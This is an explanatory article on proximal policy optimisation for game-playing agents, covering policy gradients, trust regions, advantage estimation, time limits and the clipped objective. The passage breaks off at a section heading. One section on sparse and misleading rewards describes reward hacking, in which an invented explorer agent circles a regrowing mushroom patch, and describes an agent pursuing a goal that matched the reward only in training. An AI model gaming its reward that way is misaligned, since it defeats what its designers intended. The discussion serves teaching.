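# Proximal policy optimisation for game-playing agents: how it works and how it behaves under sparse or misleading rewards

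## Games, rewards and policy gradients: the background

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Training alternates between two phases. The current version of the program plays for a while, then an optimiser uses the record of that play to make many small adjustments to the program. Researchers have used PPO to train agents for many games, including the team strategy game Dota 2, the territorial war game Generals.io and Pokémon Red.

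Games suit the method because a computer can play them repeatedly and collecting the score takes no extra work. But the score also causes much of the trouble. Many games give a reward only at the very end, and if a designer adds points along the way, the agent may learn to collect those points instead of playing the game as intended.

### A small game in reinforcement-learning terms

In an invented game called Cave, an explorer starts in a dark cave laid out in squares and has to reach the exit, 60 moves away by the shortest route. Before each move, the agent (the program that plays) receives an *observation*, here the squares around the explorer, and picks an *action*, which is to move north, south, east or west. An *episode* is one playthrough, which ends at the exit or after 200 moves. After every move, the agent receives a number called the *reward*, which is 1 for reaching the exit and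 0 for everything else. In a two-player game, the opponent's moves would count as part of the agent's surroundings.

The *state* is the full situation of the game, including its hidden parts. An observation may omit some of it. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of its reinforcement learning course, notes that *s* usually stands for both, as it does in the formulas below.

What the agent should maximise is the *return*, the sum of future rewards, each shrunk according to its delay:

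$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, an explorer who takes the shortest route earns 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55, and one who runs out of time earns 0. Discounting favours quick exits and keeps the sum finite in games that never end. It also creates an *effective horizon* of roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, or 100 moves here, beyond which rewards count for little.

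The *policy*, written π_θ(a|s), is a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each action; θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. A second learned function, the *critic*, estimates V(s), the return to expect from state *s* if the current policy plays on. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than that expectation:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on.

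Suppose the starting square of Cave has passages only to the east and west, a partly trained policy picks each with probability 0.5, and the critic estimates the square's value at 0.3. In one episode the explorer goes east and finds the exit in 60 moves. The return is 0.55, so the estimated advantage of going east is +0.25. In another episode the explorer goes west and wanders until time runs out. The return is 0, so the estimated advantage of going west is −0.3.

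### The policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods turn such estimates into changes to the weights. The most common estimator of the direction in which to change them, and the first equation of the PPO paper, is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The hats mark estimates, and the sum averages over the N moves in a batch of play. The PPO paper and the later formulas here write this average as Ê_t. The term ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t|s_t) is the direction in weight space that most increases the log probability of the action the agent took. The advantage multiplies this term, so it sets which way and how strongly the weights are pushed. If the action was better than the critic expected, the advantage is positive and the weights move in that direction, making the action more likely. A negative advantage reverses the movement, and an advantage of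 zero leaves the weights unchanged. The formula uses only the policy's probabilities and the advantages estimated from play, so it can be computed without knowing the rules of the game.

Suppose each direction in Cave has one adjustable score, starting at zero, and the probability of choosing that direction is proportional to *e* raised to its score. One gradient step of size 1 on the eastward episode raises the east score by 0.125 and lowers the west score by the same amount, which increases the probability of going east from 0.50 to 0.56. A step on the westward episode instead would also make east more likely, because it lowers the west score.

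Using raw returns instead of advantages would keep the gradient estimate correct on average but make it much noisier. Stanford's *Policy Gradients* (2026), a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with a simulated humanoid that earns reward for forward velocity. If the sampled attempts include running, steady walking, stumbling and falling forwards, all four earn positive reward, so the raw gradient makes all of them more likely, even the fall. Subtracting the average reward from each attempt's reward makes the gradient push below-average attempts to become less likely. The critic estimates the average to subtract for each state.

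### Why a batch is good for one step

The estimator is valid only for data that the current policy produced, because it averages over situations and actions at the frequency with which they occur under that policy, and those frequencies change when the policy does. Learning under this restriction is called *on-policy*. It needs a lot of data, because the algorithm has to discard each batch after one adjustment and play again. A hundred episodes of Cave can run to 20,000 moves, which are used for only one small update. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, Plaat (2020) calls this sample inefficiency the biggest drawback of on-policy methods. Their advantage is that they optimise the policy of interest directly and fairly stably.

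The obvious economy is to take several steps on the same batch. In software, programmers usually obtain the gradient by differentiating the objective

$$L^{PG}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat{A}_t\right]$$

and nothing prevents them from climbing it for longer. But the objective is a device for producing the right gradient at the starting point. It does not measure how well the policy plays. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a later chapter of the same course, warns that after the first step the link to performance is gone, and that performance usually collapses if one carries on.

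In Cave, for example, ten steps of size 1 on the single westward episode cut the probability of going west from 0.5 to below 0.01. Further steps would keep lowering it, since a negative advantage multiplied by log π grows without limit as π approaches zero. Fresh data would slow the decline, because a policy that seldom goes west produces few westward episodes to learn from. In the stale batch, westward episodes remain as common as they were when the policy went west half the time. If there were a shorter route to the exit in the west and the recorded episode was just unlucky, the policy would now generate almost no play that could correct the mistake. Plaat makes the general point that once on-policy learning goes in a wrong direction, it has no other information to correct it.

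The experimental evidence is slightly indirect because it comes from a close relative of L^PG, which is built on probability ratios and also puts no limit on the size of the update. Schulman and colleagues ran several objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds per task and a million timesteps per run, and rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. The unlimited objective averaged −0.39, worse than random play, while PPO's clipped objective averaged 0.82. A very low score on one task, a running robot called half cheetah, pulled the unlimited objective's average below zero. For L^PG itself, Schulman and colleagues report only that results were "similar or worse", without giving the scores.

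### Trust region policy optimisation

Two years earlier, *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) had addressed the same problem with an algorithm, TRPO, that limits how far each update may move the policy. The gradient gives the direction of an update but not its size. Distance in weight space is a poor guide to size, because a small change in the weights can change performance greatly, according to OpenAI's tutorial page on the algorithm, also titled *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. TRPO therefore measures an update by how much it changes the policy's behaviour.

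Its yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For an old and a new policy in a state *s* it is

$$D_{KL}(\pi_{old}\,\|\,\pi_{new})[s] = \sum_a \pi_{old}(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_{old}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{new}(a \mid s)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities move further apart. It is not a true distance, since swapping the policies changes the value. In Cave, the single step that raised the probability of east from 0.50 to 0.56 has a KL divergence of about 0.008. The ten steps that reduced the probability of west to almost zero come to about 1.7.

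The theory behind TRPO is a guarantee. Let η(π) be the expected return of a policy, and let L(π_new) be a prediction of the new policy's return that uses the old policy's advantages and pretends that the agent will keep visiting the same states as before. The prediction is accurate for tiny changes and degrades with larger ones, and Schulman and colleagues bounded the damage:

$$\eta(\pi_{new}) \ge L(\pi_{new}) - C\,\max_s D_{KL}(\pi_{old}\,\|\,\pi_{new})[s], \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

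Here ε is the largest advantage in absolute value. If the advantages are exact, an update that raises the right-hand side cannot make the policy worse. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds its method on this bound, though the paper is not about games.

Taken literally, though, the bound is useless for training. With γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times ε, and any penalty of that size permits only minute steps. So TRPO drops the penalty for a hard limit, and replaces the worst state with an average over the states visited:

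$$\text{maximise } \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{old}(a_t \mid s_t)}\hat{A}_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[D_{KL}(\pi_{old}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)[s_t]\right] \le \delta$$

The fraction is the *probability ratio*, which adjusts for the new policy choosing the recorded actions more or less often than the old one did. The 2015 experiments used δ = 0.01. If the starting square were the only state, the small step in Cave would stay within the limit and the ten-step slide would exceed it by a factor of about 170. Because the limit applies to an average, an update can satisfy it despite a large change in a rarely visited state, and the formal guarantee no longer holds.

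TRPO learned swimming, hopping and walking for simulated robots, while an older method that used a fixed penalty instead of the limit never learned to hop or walk forward. On the video game Pong, both TRPO variants scored 20.9, about as well as the best earlier programs, but on Breakout they scored 10.8 and 34.2, compared with 168 for deep Q-learning. These results come from one run per game.

To solve the constrained problem, TRPO approximates the KL limit by its curvature, finds a step with the conjugate gradient method, and then shortens the step until the limit holds and the objective has improved. By 2017 Schulman and colleagues considered this relatively complicated. It also didn't work with networks that have built-in noise, such as dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, or with networks in which the policy and critic share weights. They wanted TRPO's reliability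 using only ordinary gradient steps. A fixed KL penalty, the simplest option, was not enough because no single strength suited every problem, or even one problem from start to finish. PPO's main solution was to clip the probability ratio, which removes the incentive to push it outside a set range, usually 0.8 to 1.2.

### Sparse and misleading rewards

These mechanisms control how the policy changes in response to advantages. The advantages depend on the reward, so if the reward is misleading, even a careful update moves the policy in the wrong direction.

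A *sparse reward* is zero on almost every step. Cave has one, and so do the classic board games, which Plaat says usually give +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any intermediate position. According to Stanford's slides, policy gradients work best with dense rewards and large batches. *Reward shaping* means adding intermediate rewards to guide learning towards the real objective, such as a small reward for every new square the explorer enters. A reward is *misleading* if pursuing it leads the agent away from what the designer wanted, either immediately or in the long run. The forward-velocity reward for the humanoid can be misleading from the start, because an untrained robot that falls forwards scores higher than one that stands still.

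Three different failures can follow, and people who watch an agent play badly often confuse them.

**PPO never finds the reward.** An untrained explorer in Cave moves more or less at random, and 200 random moves will hardly ever cover a 60-move route. Every return is zero, so the critic learns to predict zero, and the advantages and the gradient are zero too. This happens even though the reward matches exactly what the designer wants.

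**PPO maximises the reward it is given, even when that reward does not express the designer's aim.** To help the explorer, the designer gives a reward of 0.1 for each mushroom eaten, but mushrooms grow back in a patch beside the start. An explorer who circles the patch and eats one every five moves gets a return of about 1.7 by the time limit, against 0.55 for walking straight to the exit. Circling is the better policy by the stated reward, and a better optimiser would only circle more efficiently. This is *reward exploitation*, often called reward hacking.

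The explorer may also circle the patch because the policy has not found a larger reward. If the patch holds five mushrooms that never grow back, eating them and then leaving by the exit earns more than staying, but the policy may stay anyway. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* describes how a policy typically becomes less random as it exploits rewards it has already found, and can get stuck in a local optimum as a result. Better exploration could fix this problem, but it would not fix the circling that occurs when the mushrooms regrow. Comparing the return of the agent's behaviour with the return of the behaviour the designer intended shows which problem is present.

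**PPO can learn a goal that matches the reward only during training.** Suppose there are no mushrooms, and a lamp hangs over the exit in every training cave. Walking to the exit and walking to the lamp then produce the same moves and the same returns, so the gradient cannot favour either goal. The trained explorer reaches the exit every time, but in a cave where the lamp hangs somewhere else, it may walk to the lamp and stay there until time runs out. The reward was correct throughout, and PPO trained the explorer to earn it. This failure doesn't show up in training scores, but it does when the original reward is measured in the new cave. With the regrowing mushrooms, that measurement would still be high.

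## From rewards to advantages

A policy-gradient step needs an advantage for every recorded move, but the game supplies only rewards, and sometimes just one at the end. PPO estimates the advantages from these rewards and the critic's value predictions.

### Collecting a batch

PPO runs N copies of the game in parallel and plays T moves in each, all with the same frozen policy. In Cave, N = 8 and T = 128 would give a batch of 1,024 moves. For every move, the program stores the observation, the action, the probability the policy gave that action, the reward, the critic's estimate V(s), and whether the episode ended. If an explorer reaches the exit, that copy starts a new episode and the recording continues. After T moves, the critic also evaluates the state each copy has reached. The program then computes the advantages, updates both networks, and resumes each game where it left off.

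Parallel copies of the game make a batch more varied than one long game would, and the hardware can run the policy on all N observations together. The speed gain depends on the game. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Gymnasium*, a paper on a widely used library of reinforcement-learning environments. Giving each copy its own process slowed a simple pole-balancing task but sped up the spacecraft game Lunar Lander on a computer with plenty of memory.

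A segment is usually much shorter than a game, partly because data from a whole game can be out of date by the time it is used for training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), describes this problem in OpenAI Five, the PPO-trained system that beat the Dota 2 world champions in 2019. In an early version, the machines playing the game sent their data only after a complete match, when it could be several hours and thousands of gradient steps old. Gradients computed from it were often useless or harmful. The final version sent data every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play.

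### Bootstrapping where the segment stops

Cutting a game into segments leaves most moves without a known outcome. PPO therefore substitutes the critic's estimate of the last state for the rewards that would have followed. This is *bootstrapping*, and the simplest advantage estimate that uses it is

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^l r_{t+l} \;+\; \gamma^{T-t} V(s_T) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose a segment of Cave ends with the explorer on a square that the critic values at 0.8. Ten moves earlier, the explorer stood on a square valued at 0.6. The move it made from there gets an advantage of 0.99¹⁰ × 0.8 − 0.6, or about 0.12, although the explorer has not yet earned any reward.

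### Generalised advantage estimation

Bootstrapping can happen after any number of moves. The shortest version does so after one, which gives the *one-step error*

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The temporal-difference error δ is the reward plus the critic's discounted estimate after the move, minus its estimate before the move. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving without reward from a square valued at 0.3 to one valued at 0.4 gives δ = 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.3, or about 0.10. If the critic were exactly right, δ would equal the advantage on average.

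Adding the next error, discounted once, gives a two-step estimate:

$$\delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 V(s_{t+2}) - V(s_t)$$

The two terms in V(s_{t+1}) cancel. In the same way, the sum of the first k discounted errors contains k real rewards and one critic estimate, for the state k moves later. Call this sum Â^(k). *Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) averages all these sums, giving Â^(k) the weight (1−λ)λ^(k−1), where λ lies between 0 and 1. The error δ_{t+l} appears in every sum with k greater than l, and the weights of those sums add up to λ^l. The average therefore simplifies to

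$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) analysed this estimator in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, and credit earlier work with the formula itself. PPO stops the sum at the end of the segment:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The last error, δ_{T−1}, comes T−t−1 moves after move t, so its weight is (γλ)^{T−t−1}. Equation 11 of the PPO paper, which writes the sum out term by term, misprints this exponent as T−t+1. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) has the correct exponent. Programs usually compute the sum in one backward pass, starting from Â_T = 0 and using Â_t = δ_t + γλÂ_{t+1}.

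The parameter λ sets how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 0 only δ_t remains, so any error in the critic directly affects the estimate. At λ = 1, over a complete episode, the estimate is the actual return minus V(s_t). It is correct on average however bad the critic is, but it is noisy because it includes the randomness of every later move. More data averages out noise (*variance*) but not systematic error (*bias*). Schulman and colleagues warn in the GAE paper that bias can lead training to a poor solution that isn't even a local optimum.

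The discount γ also reduces noise by shrinking distant rewards, but if the designer cares about the total score, γ below 1 introduces bias even with a perfect critic. A λ below 1 introduces bias only when the critic is wrong, which is probably why the best λ was lower than the best γ in their experiments. On pole-balancing, γ between 0.96 and 0.99 and λ between 0.92 and 0.99 worked best. On a walking biped, the best ranges were 0.99 to 0.995 for γ and 0.96 to 0.99 for λ. These runs used TRPO on simulated control tasks, but OpenAI Five later used a similar λ of 0.95, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists that value as a common starting point.

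### One reward at the end

Suppose an explorer finds the exit of Cave for the first time. The critic is untrained and outputs zero everywhere, γ is 0.99 and λ is 0.95. Every δ is zero except the last, which is 1. An action k steps before the reward then receives credit of

$$(\gamma\lambda)^k = 0.9405^k$$

Generalised advantage estimation weights a temporal-difference error k steps after a move by (γλ)^k. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the weight is 0.54 at 10 steps, about 0.05 at 50 and 0.002 at 100. A reward at the end of a game therefore strongly affects the advantage estimates for the last few moves and barely affects those for the early ones, even if an early move decided the outcome.

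The critic learns from the same episode. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes a common training target, which is the old estimate plus the new advantage. After one iteration, the critic therefore gives some value to squares near the exit. When the explorer next walks the route, moves towards those squares also produce positive errors, and GAE spreads these further back. The table shows the critic's estimates, assuming that the explorer repeats the same route, the whole route fits into one segment, and the critic fits its targets exactly.

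| Steps before the reward | After 1 iteration | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.541 | 0.826 | 0.904 | 0.904 | 0.904 |
| 50 | 0.047 | 0.169 | 0.542 | 0.605 | 0.605 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.160 | 0.356 | 0.366 |
| 200 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.134 |

Real training is slower because the policy changes, the explorer often fails to reach the exit, and a network adjusts only part of the way towards its targets. A critic trained on complete discounted returns, as in the GAE experiments, could learn the values in the last column from a single pass, but its targets would be noisier.

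Once the critic has learned the route, following it earns an advantage near zero because the critic already predicts success. Leaving the route brings an immediate penalty. A step from a square valued at 0.6 to one valued at 0.5 has a δ of about −0.1, even if the exit is still 50 moves away. A good critic therefore provides feedback on the current move even when the reward is distant. The one-step error has the same form as potential-based shaping, which adds rewards without changing which policy is best. Here, the critic's value estimates serve as the potential.

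### Three limits on how far a reward reaches

Three numbers are easy to confuse here, because each is a count of steps and each seems to say how far ahead PPO looks.

| Limit | Cave | OpenAI Five | A reward further away than this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment length, T | 128 moves | 256 steps (34 seconds) | affects the advantage only through V(s_T) |
| Credit window, 1/(1−γλ) | 17 moves | 20 steps (under 3 seconds) | affects the advantage mainly through the critic |
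| Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | 100 moves | 1,400 steps (3 minutes), later 6,300 (14 minutes) | counts for little in the return itself |

In a strategy game of 400 moves with a single reward of 1 for winning, and with the same settings as in Cave, the cuts fall after moves 128, 256 and 384 if the first segment begins with the game. Only the last 16 moves then share a segment with the win. With an untrained critic, the first 384 moves all receive an advantage of zero, whatever the value of λ. A later iteration can improve on this once the critic has learned to recognise positions close to winning.

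Setting T to 400 would put the whole game into one segment, but the credit window would still be 17 moves. A move 100 steps before the win would get a credit of 0.002, and the first move almost none. Here too, the critic can carry the signal back over later iterations. A higher λ speeds this up but adds noise. A longer segment requires more play between updates or fewer parallel games.

The critic cannot extend the effective horizon, however, because the returns it predicts are already discounted. Even a perfect critic would value the win at only 0.018 from the first move. If the game also gives a reward of 0.1 for capturing a piece, a capture ten moves away is worth 0.09, five times as much as the win. This especially affects early choices with late consequences, such as picking the first Pokémon in Pokémon Red. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the value of the win at the first move to 0.67,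 but only lengthens the credit window from 17 moves to 20.

The three limits differed widely in OpenAI Five. Its matches lasted about 20,000 steps, or 45 minutes, while its credit window was under three seconds. Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued training it with longer ones. Its win rate against the starting version rose with horizons of up to 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains diminished. A follow-up, *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), gives a discount of 1 − 1/6300, which corresponds to the 14 minutes in the table, and reports that the network's memory was trained on 16 steps at a time. So no single limit has to cover the whole game. But OpenAI Five also received rewards for gathering resources and other intermediate events, which its developers considered important for successful training, so its success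 doesn't show that a critic can carry a lone win signal back over 20,000 steps.

### When the critic is wrong

The advantage estimates depend on the critic, so errors in its values can reinforce the wrong moves. Suppose the critic values one dead-end square in Cave at 0.5 when the correct value is zero. With λ = 0, this error raises the estimated advantage of moving into the dead end by 0.495. With λ = 0.95, it raises the estimate by only 0.025, because an opposite error on the following move cancels most of it.

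However, a neural network tends to give similar estimates to similar situations, so its mistakes often cover whole regions. If the critic overvalues every square of a long side passage by 0.5 and the explorer stays inside, the move into the passage gets a false bonus of about 0.42 even with λ = 0.95, and the policy becomes more likely to go in. Lower returns than predicted will eventually reduce the critic's estimates, but by then the policy has to unlearn the detour.

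Critics can be badly wrong without this showing up in their training error. Ilyas and colleagues examined PPO and TRPO on simulated robots and found that the critics fitted their training targets well, including on new data. But on a walking task, their estimates were off by about 50% from the policy's actual returns. The targets are partly built from the critic's own earlier estimates, so matching them does not guarantee accuracy. These critics were still useful, as agents trained with one earned almost ten times as much reward as agents trained without. In *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, Marchesini and Amato (2023) found critics stuck in poor local optima. They searched among slightly altered copies of the critic for a better one, which produced policies with higher returns on robot-control tasks.

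Schulman and colleagues computed each batch's advantages before updating the critic on that batch. If they had updated the critic first and it had fit the batch perfectly, every δ would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing.

Advantage estimates for moves near the end of a segment depend most on the critic, since few real rewards follow those moves before the segment ends. The estimate for the last move uses only that move's δ. *Partial advantage estimator for proximal policy optimization* (2023) proposes using only part of each segment's estimates, with an intermediate cut-off to balance bias against variance.

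Truncating the sum also distorts the weights of the estimates in it, as Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*. The longest available estimate gets all the weight that GAE would give to estimates reaching beyond the end. For the tenth move from the end, with λ = 0.95, its weight is 0.63 instead of 0.03. Döring and colleagues rescaled the weights to restore the intended proportions, and PPO learned Lunar Lander substantially faster over 20 random seeds when the rescaling took account of where each episode ended. But Lunar Lander gives rewards throughout the descent. With a single reward at the end and a critic still at zero, the correction would cut the credit for that tenth-last move from 0.58 to 0.07, so it could slow down the first stage of learning from a sparse reward.

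### Time limits and real endings

An episode can stop because the game is over or because the program cuts it off, for example at a time limit. Towers and colleagues call the first *termination* and the second *truncation*. After termination there are no more rewards, so the value of the next state is zero. After truncation the agent could have earned more rewards, so the program should bootstrap from the critic's estimate of the final state's value.

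Suppose Cave's designer stops episodes after 200 moves only to rescue explorers who are stuck. An explorer reaches this limit just after stepping from a square valued at 0.97 to one valued at 0.98. With bootstrapping, δ is 0.99 × 0.98 − 0.97, which is roughly zero, as it should be for an ordinary step along a known route. If the program treats the cut-off as a real ending, δ is −0.97. The policy then learns to avoid a good move, and the critic learns that a square beside the exit is sometimes worthless.

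In code, this takes two separate switches:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma(1-d_t)V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda(1-e_t)\hat{A}_{t+1}$$

Here d_t is 1 only at a real ending, while e_t is 1 at any end of an episode, including a time-out. Episodes follow one another in the same recording, and e_t stops credit from the next episode from passing back into the previous one. At a time-out, s_{t+1} has to be the last state of the old episode, not the first state of the new one. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes fast code for these calculations, also distinguishes real endings and time-outs from the end of a segment, where the game continues in the next batch.

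In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) compared standard PPO with PPO that bootstraps at time-outs. In one task, a ball had to push a cube to a target. Each success earned a reward of 1, and a new target then appeared. Training episodes lasted 50 steps and test episodes 1,000. PPO with bootstrapping reached far more targets. With bootstrapping, a one-legged robot trained in episodes of a few hundred steps also learned to hop for at least a million steps.

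Sometimes the time limit is part of the game, as when Cave floods after 200 moves or a board game is declared a draw after a fixed number of moves. The limit is then a real ending, and the program should not bootstrap. The agent also needs to know how much time remains, because the same position is worth less when little time is left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the player can either wait, which earns nothing, or jump once for a reward of 1, after which the player loses 1 on every further step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, which is impossible without knowing the time. When they added the remaining time to PPO's observations, performance improved on many of 19 simulated control tasks. The hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained extra distance but would have been a bad idea if the episode had continued.

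## The clipped objective

Once every move in the batch has an advantage estimate, PPO updates the policy. It takes many gradient steps on each batch, so it needs an objective that stays useful after the first step.

### How clipping works

Like TRPO, PPO builds its objective on the probability ratio, written ρ here because *r* already stands for the reward:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{old}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

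Before the first step, every ratio is 1. The clipped objective, which Schulman and colleagues proposed in the PPO paper, is

$$L^{CLIP}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1−ε and 1+ε by replacing any value outside this range with the nearer endpoint. With ε = 0.2, a ratio of 1.5 becomes 1.2. For each move, the objective multiplies the advantage by both the original and the clipped ratio and takes the smaller product.

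Suppose the old policy gave an action a probability of 0.10, and its estimated advantage is +2. Making the action more likely increases the objective until the probability reaches 0.12, where the objective is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. Above 0.12, the objective stays at 2.4 and the gradient is zero. If the advantage is −2 instead, making the action less likely increases the objective from −2 until the probability reaches 0.08, where the objective is 0.8 × −2 = −1.6. Below 0.08, the gradient is again zero.

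| | Ratio below 0.8 (e.g. new probability 0.05) | Ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 (e.g. 0.10) | Ratio above 1.2 (e.g. 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage +2 | objective 1.0, gradient raises the probability | objective 2.0, gradient raises the probability | objective 2.4, **gradient zero** |
| Advantage −2 | objective −1.6, **gradient zero** | objective −2.0, gradient lowers the probability | objective −3.0, gradient lowers the probability |

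In the bottom right cell, a bad action has become more likely. This can happen because the network uses the same weights in every state, so a step that makes an action more likely in one position may also make it more likely in similar positions where it is a mistake. The clipped product is constant at −2.4, so on its own it would give no gradient to undo the change. The minimum selects the unclipped product, −3.0, whose gradient keeps lowering the action's probability. In the top left cell, a good action has become less likely, and the gradient keeps raising its probability. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tested the clipped product without the minimum in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, and it failed on all their simulated robotics tasks.

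Where clipping is inactive, the gradient for a move is

$$\rho_t\,\hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The first step on each batch is an ordinary policy-gradient step, because ρ is still 1. Döring and colleagues build their convergence proof on this fact and treat the later steps as increasingly biased versions of the same gradient. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) uses the related observation that clipping alters the gradient only for moves whose ratio is at or past the boundary for their advantage's sign. The analysis can therefore split an update into a smooth part and a distortion weighted by how often moves reach that boundary.

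Taking the minimum also makes L^CLIP a lower bound on the unclipped objective, which is why Schulman and colleagues call it pessimistic. The theory behind TRPO gives a lower bound on the new policy's return, which L^CLIP does not.

### The full loss and the training loop

PPO trains the critic at the same time as the policy and usually adds an entropy bonus. If the two networks share weights, a single objective has to cover everything:

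$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[L_t^{CLIP}(\theta) - c_1\left(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{targ}\right)^2 + c_2\,S[\pi_\theta](s_t)\right]$$

The second term penalises the critic for missing its training target. The third is the entropy of the policy,

$$S[\pi_\theta](s) = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

which is largest when all actions are equally likely. With two actions, it is 0.69 at probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and only 0.06 at 0.99 and 0.01. In their Atari experiments, Schulman and colleagues used c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.01, so becoming almost certain in a two-action state costs the policy about 0.006. Even a small consistent advantage outweighs this. If every advantage is zero, though, the bonus is the only term that acts directly on the policy's choices, and it pushes them towards uniform randomness.

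The complete algorithm is a loop:

1. Store the current policy as π_old and play T moves with it in each of N copies of the game.
2. Compute an advantage and a critic target for every move.
3. Shuffle the NT moves and divide them into minibatches of M moves.
4. For each minibatch, compute the probability ratios under the current weights and take one gradient step on the full objective.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the optimiser has gone through the whole batch K times. Each pass is an *epoch*.
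6. Discard the batch and return to step 1 with the updated policy.

The advantages and the old probabilities stay fixed during steps 3 to 5, while the ratios change after every gradient step. For Atari, Schulman and colleagues used eight copies of the game, 128 moves, minibatches of 256 and three epochs, which gives 12 gradient steps per batch. Their clipping range started at ε = 0.1 and shrank to zero over training. For simulated robots, they used segments of 2,048 moves, minibatches of 64 and ten epochs, which gives 320 gradient steps per batch with one copy of the simulator.

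### The KL-penalty variant

The PPO paper also describes a version without clipping. It subtracts a penalty for the KL divergence between the old and the new policy:

$$L^{KLPEN}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\rho_t\hat{A}_t - \beta\,D_{KL}(\pi_{old}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)[s_t]\right]$$

No fixed β suits every problem, so the program adjusts it after each batch by comparing the average divergence d with a target. It halves β if d is less than the target divided by 1.5 and doubles β if d is more than 1.5 times the target. With a target of 0.01, for example, a divergence of 0.03 doubles β for the next batch. The program doesn't undo the update that went too far, but Schulman and colleagues found that such updates are rare and that β adjusts quickly.

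### The results of 2017

In their comparison on seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues also tested the KL penalties and other clipping ranges. As before, a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1.

| Objective | Settings | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | none | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
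| Fixed KL penalty | β = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

Every form of restraint did far better than none. The evidence for clipping over a penalty is weaker. The best clipping range beat the best adaptive penalty by 0.08, but clipping with ε = 0.3 scored lower than the best setting of either penalty. Each average covers only 21 runs, all using robots with continuous actions and no entropy bonus.

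The second comparison tested PPO against two other methods on 49 Atari games, with three runs per game. One was A2C, an on-policy method that also has a critic, and the other was ACER, which stores past play and learns from it again. PPO had the highest average reward over the whole of training in 30 games, against 18 for ACER and one for A2C. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER had the highest average reward in 28 games, PPO in 19 and A2C in one, with one tie. PPO therefore tended to learn faster, while ACER more often finished with the better policy. Schulman and colleagues argued that PPO performed similarly to ACER and was much simpler.

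A count of wins doesn't show how far apart the scores were. In Kangaroo, PPO finished with 9,929 points and ACER with 50. In Video Pinball, PPO finished with 37,389 and ACER with 156,226. These comparisons explain why researchers adopted PPO in 2017, but they involve only algorithms of that time, so they are weak evidence of how PPO would rank today.

### Clipping does not bound the change in the policy

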